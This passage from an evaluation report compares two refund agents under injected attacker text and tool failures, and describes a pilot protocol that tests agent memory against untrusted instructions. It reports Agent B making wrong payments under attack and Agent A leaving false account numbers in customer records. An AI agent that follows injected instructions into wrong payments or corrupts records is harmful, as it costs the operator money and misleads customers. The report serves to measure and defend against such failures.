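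The researchers built a pilot protocol, AOEP-v0, to show what better measurement could look like. It gives a memory system a series of events, such as a deletion request, a withdrawn permission or an instruction from an untrusted source. It then poses neutral questions and checks the answers against fixed rules. Across nine fault patterns, the protocol tests 15 duties that a system must perform, such as recording a deletion or reporting which permissions are now valid, and includes 41 checks that nothing forbidden has leaked.

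A reference program that applies the protocol's rules performed all 15 duties. Three systems that store the text of events each performed seven, and two that extract facts from the text performed four and three. The researchers attribute the three text stores' identical scores to their lack of a place to record, for example, which version of a permission is current. They haven't added such fields to an existing system and rerun the test, so the pilot can't establish whether doing so would enable the system to perform the remaining duties. The pilot also used small language models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

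The protocol checks whether a system logged a rollback, but it doesn't yet measure how long the rollback took, what it cost or whether it repeated any external effects.

### The verdict on agents A and B

The next table is the minimum report for the refund test, with 95% ranges in brackets. The attacker had one fixed text per episode.

| Quantity | Agent A | Agent B | Operator's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
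| Clean success | 90% (88–92) | 90% (88–92) | None |
| Average drop | 9 points (6–12) | 9 points (6–12) | None |
| Retained performance | 0.90 (0.87–0.93) | 0.90 (0.87–0.93) | At least 0.85 |
| Tail loss, worst 1% | $20 (up to $1,514) | $5,000 (at least $2,410) | At most $1,000 |
| Recovery within ten minutes | 90% (82–95) | 75% (59–87) | At least 90% |
| Mean steps to recover from ten hard errors, with failures charged 20 | 10.4, four failures | 8, no failures | None |
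| Errors left uncorrected | 10 | 10 | None |
| Correct refunds with 20% of tool calls failing | 70% (67–73) | 90% (88–92) | At least 60% |

A meets all four limits and B misses two, so on the observed results the operator should choose A. B's two failures are clear, because even the favourable end of each range misses the limit. A's passes on tail loss and recovery are less certain, because both ranges include values that would fail. The operator would need about 500 more attacked episodes without a wrong payment to confirm the tail loss result alone.

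This verdict depends on the limits as much as on the agents. If the company required 80% correct refunds with a fifth of tool calls failing, A would fail that test and B would pass. If its largest refund were $200, and a wrong payment cost no more than that, B's tail loss would be $200, well under the cap. B would then miss only the recovery limit. The operator set that limit mainly to stop money from leaving the bank, and might reasonably relax it when so little is at stake.

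Whether an agent passes also depends on which episodes a limit covers. The cap on tail loss covers only attacked episodes. If it also covered the attack-free runs with tool faults, A would still pass with 20% of calls failing, where one wrong payment gives a tail loss of $518, but would fail with 30% failing, where four wrong payments give a tail loss of $2,012. B made no wrong payments in those runs.

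None of the four limits covers the false account numbers that A left in ten customers' records. Before A goes into service, the operator should add a fifth limit requiring that no false number remain when an episode closes, and have the harness enforce it. Limits added after the results are known are suspect because they can favour the agent that someone already prefers. That concern doesn't apply here because this limit makes approval harder for the leading agent.

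### One score or several limits

A company choosing among twenty agents can't easily compare twenty tables like this one, but it could quickly rank them by a single score. A score can also give developers a reason to keep improving their agents. Under separate limits, raising an agent's retained performance from 0.86 to 0.95 doesn't change its result, while a fall from 0.851 to 0.849 turns a pass into a failure. Having several limits also makes a good agent more likely to fail by chance. If it has a 5% chance of accidentally failing each of four independent tests, it has a 19% chance of failing at least one.

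The trouble with a combined score is what it allows to cancel out. Suppose the operator averages four results on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Component | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Retained performance | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Recovery rate | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Correct refunds with 20% of tool calls failing | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Attacked episodes without a wrong payment | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Mean | 0.875 | 0.885 |

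B scores higher, although its wrong payments cost $50,000 in 1,000 episodes. B still leads if the components are multiplied, with 0.60 to A's 0.57. If the other three components share the remaining weight equally, A leads only when wrong payments get more than 62.5% of the total weight. Equal weights would also give B's developers a bad incentive, because eliminating all ten thefts would raise the score no more than one extra point of success under tool faults would.

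Weighting by severity helps only if the scale reflects real losses. The compendium includes a risk score from Rabanser and colleagues that multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of the violations, where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1. An agent with 40 low-severity violations in 1,000 tasks has a risk of 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01, the same as an agent with ten high-severity ones. This scale treats a high-severity violation as four times as bad as a low-severity one, but a wrong payment costs the refund company 250 times as much as a failed task.

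In the pilot protocol from *Always-On Agents*, a system that stores nothing passes all 41 leak checks, because it has nothing to leak, but performs none of the 15 duties. It still passes 77 of the 92 checks overall, as many as one of the two systems that extract facts and more than the other, which passes 73. *Always-On Agents* therefore reports duties and leaks separately.

A single overall score can also hide differences in recovery. *ToolMisuseBench* (2026) summarises agents' success across different budgets as the area under a curve. All three baseline agents score 0.25, but two recover from about half of the timeouts and the third from none. Baek and colleagues reviewed security evaluations using a qualitative assessment instead of a composite maturity score, and found that the studies' differing metrics limit comparison.

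Money is the most defensible common unit, because the operator can justify the weights. Yet even the average cost can favour B. If one request in 1,000 carries an attack and the tools are working, B's wrong payments make it about five cents more expensive per request than A. When a tenth of tool calls fail, A is $2 more expensive per request than B. B is therefore cheaper on average if more than about 2.5% of requests face that failure rate and the tools work for the rest.

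The operator should apply the limits first and use average cost only to rank the agents that pass. Only A passes here, so a lower average cost wouldn't be a reason to choose B.
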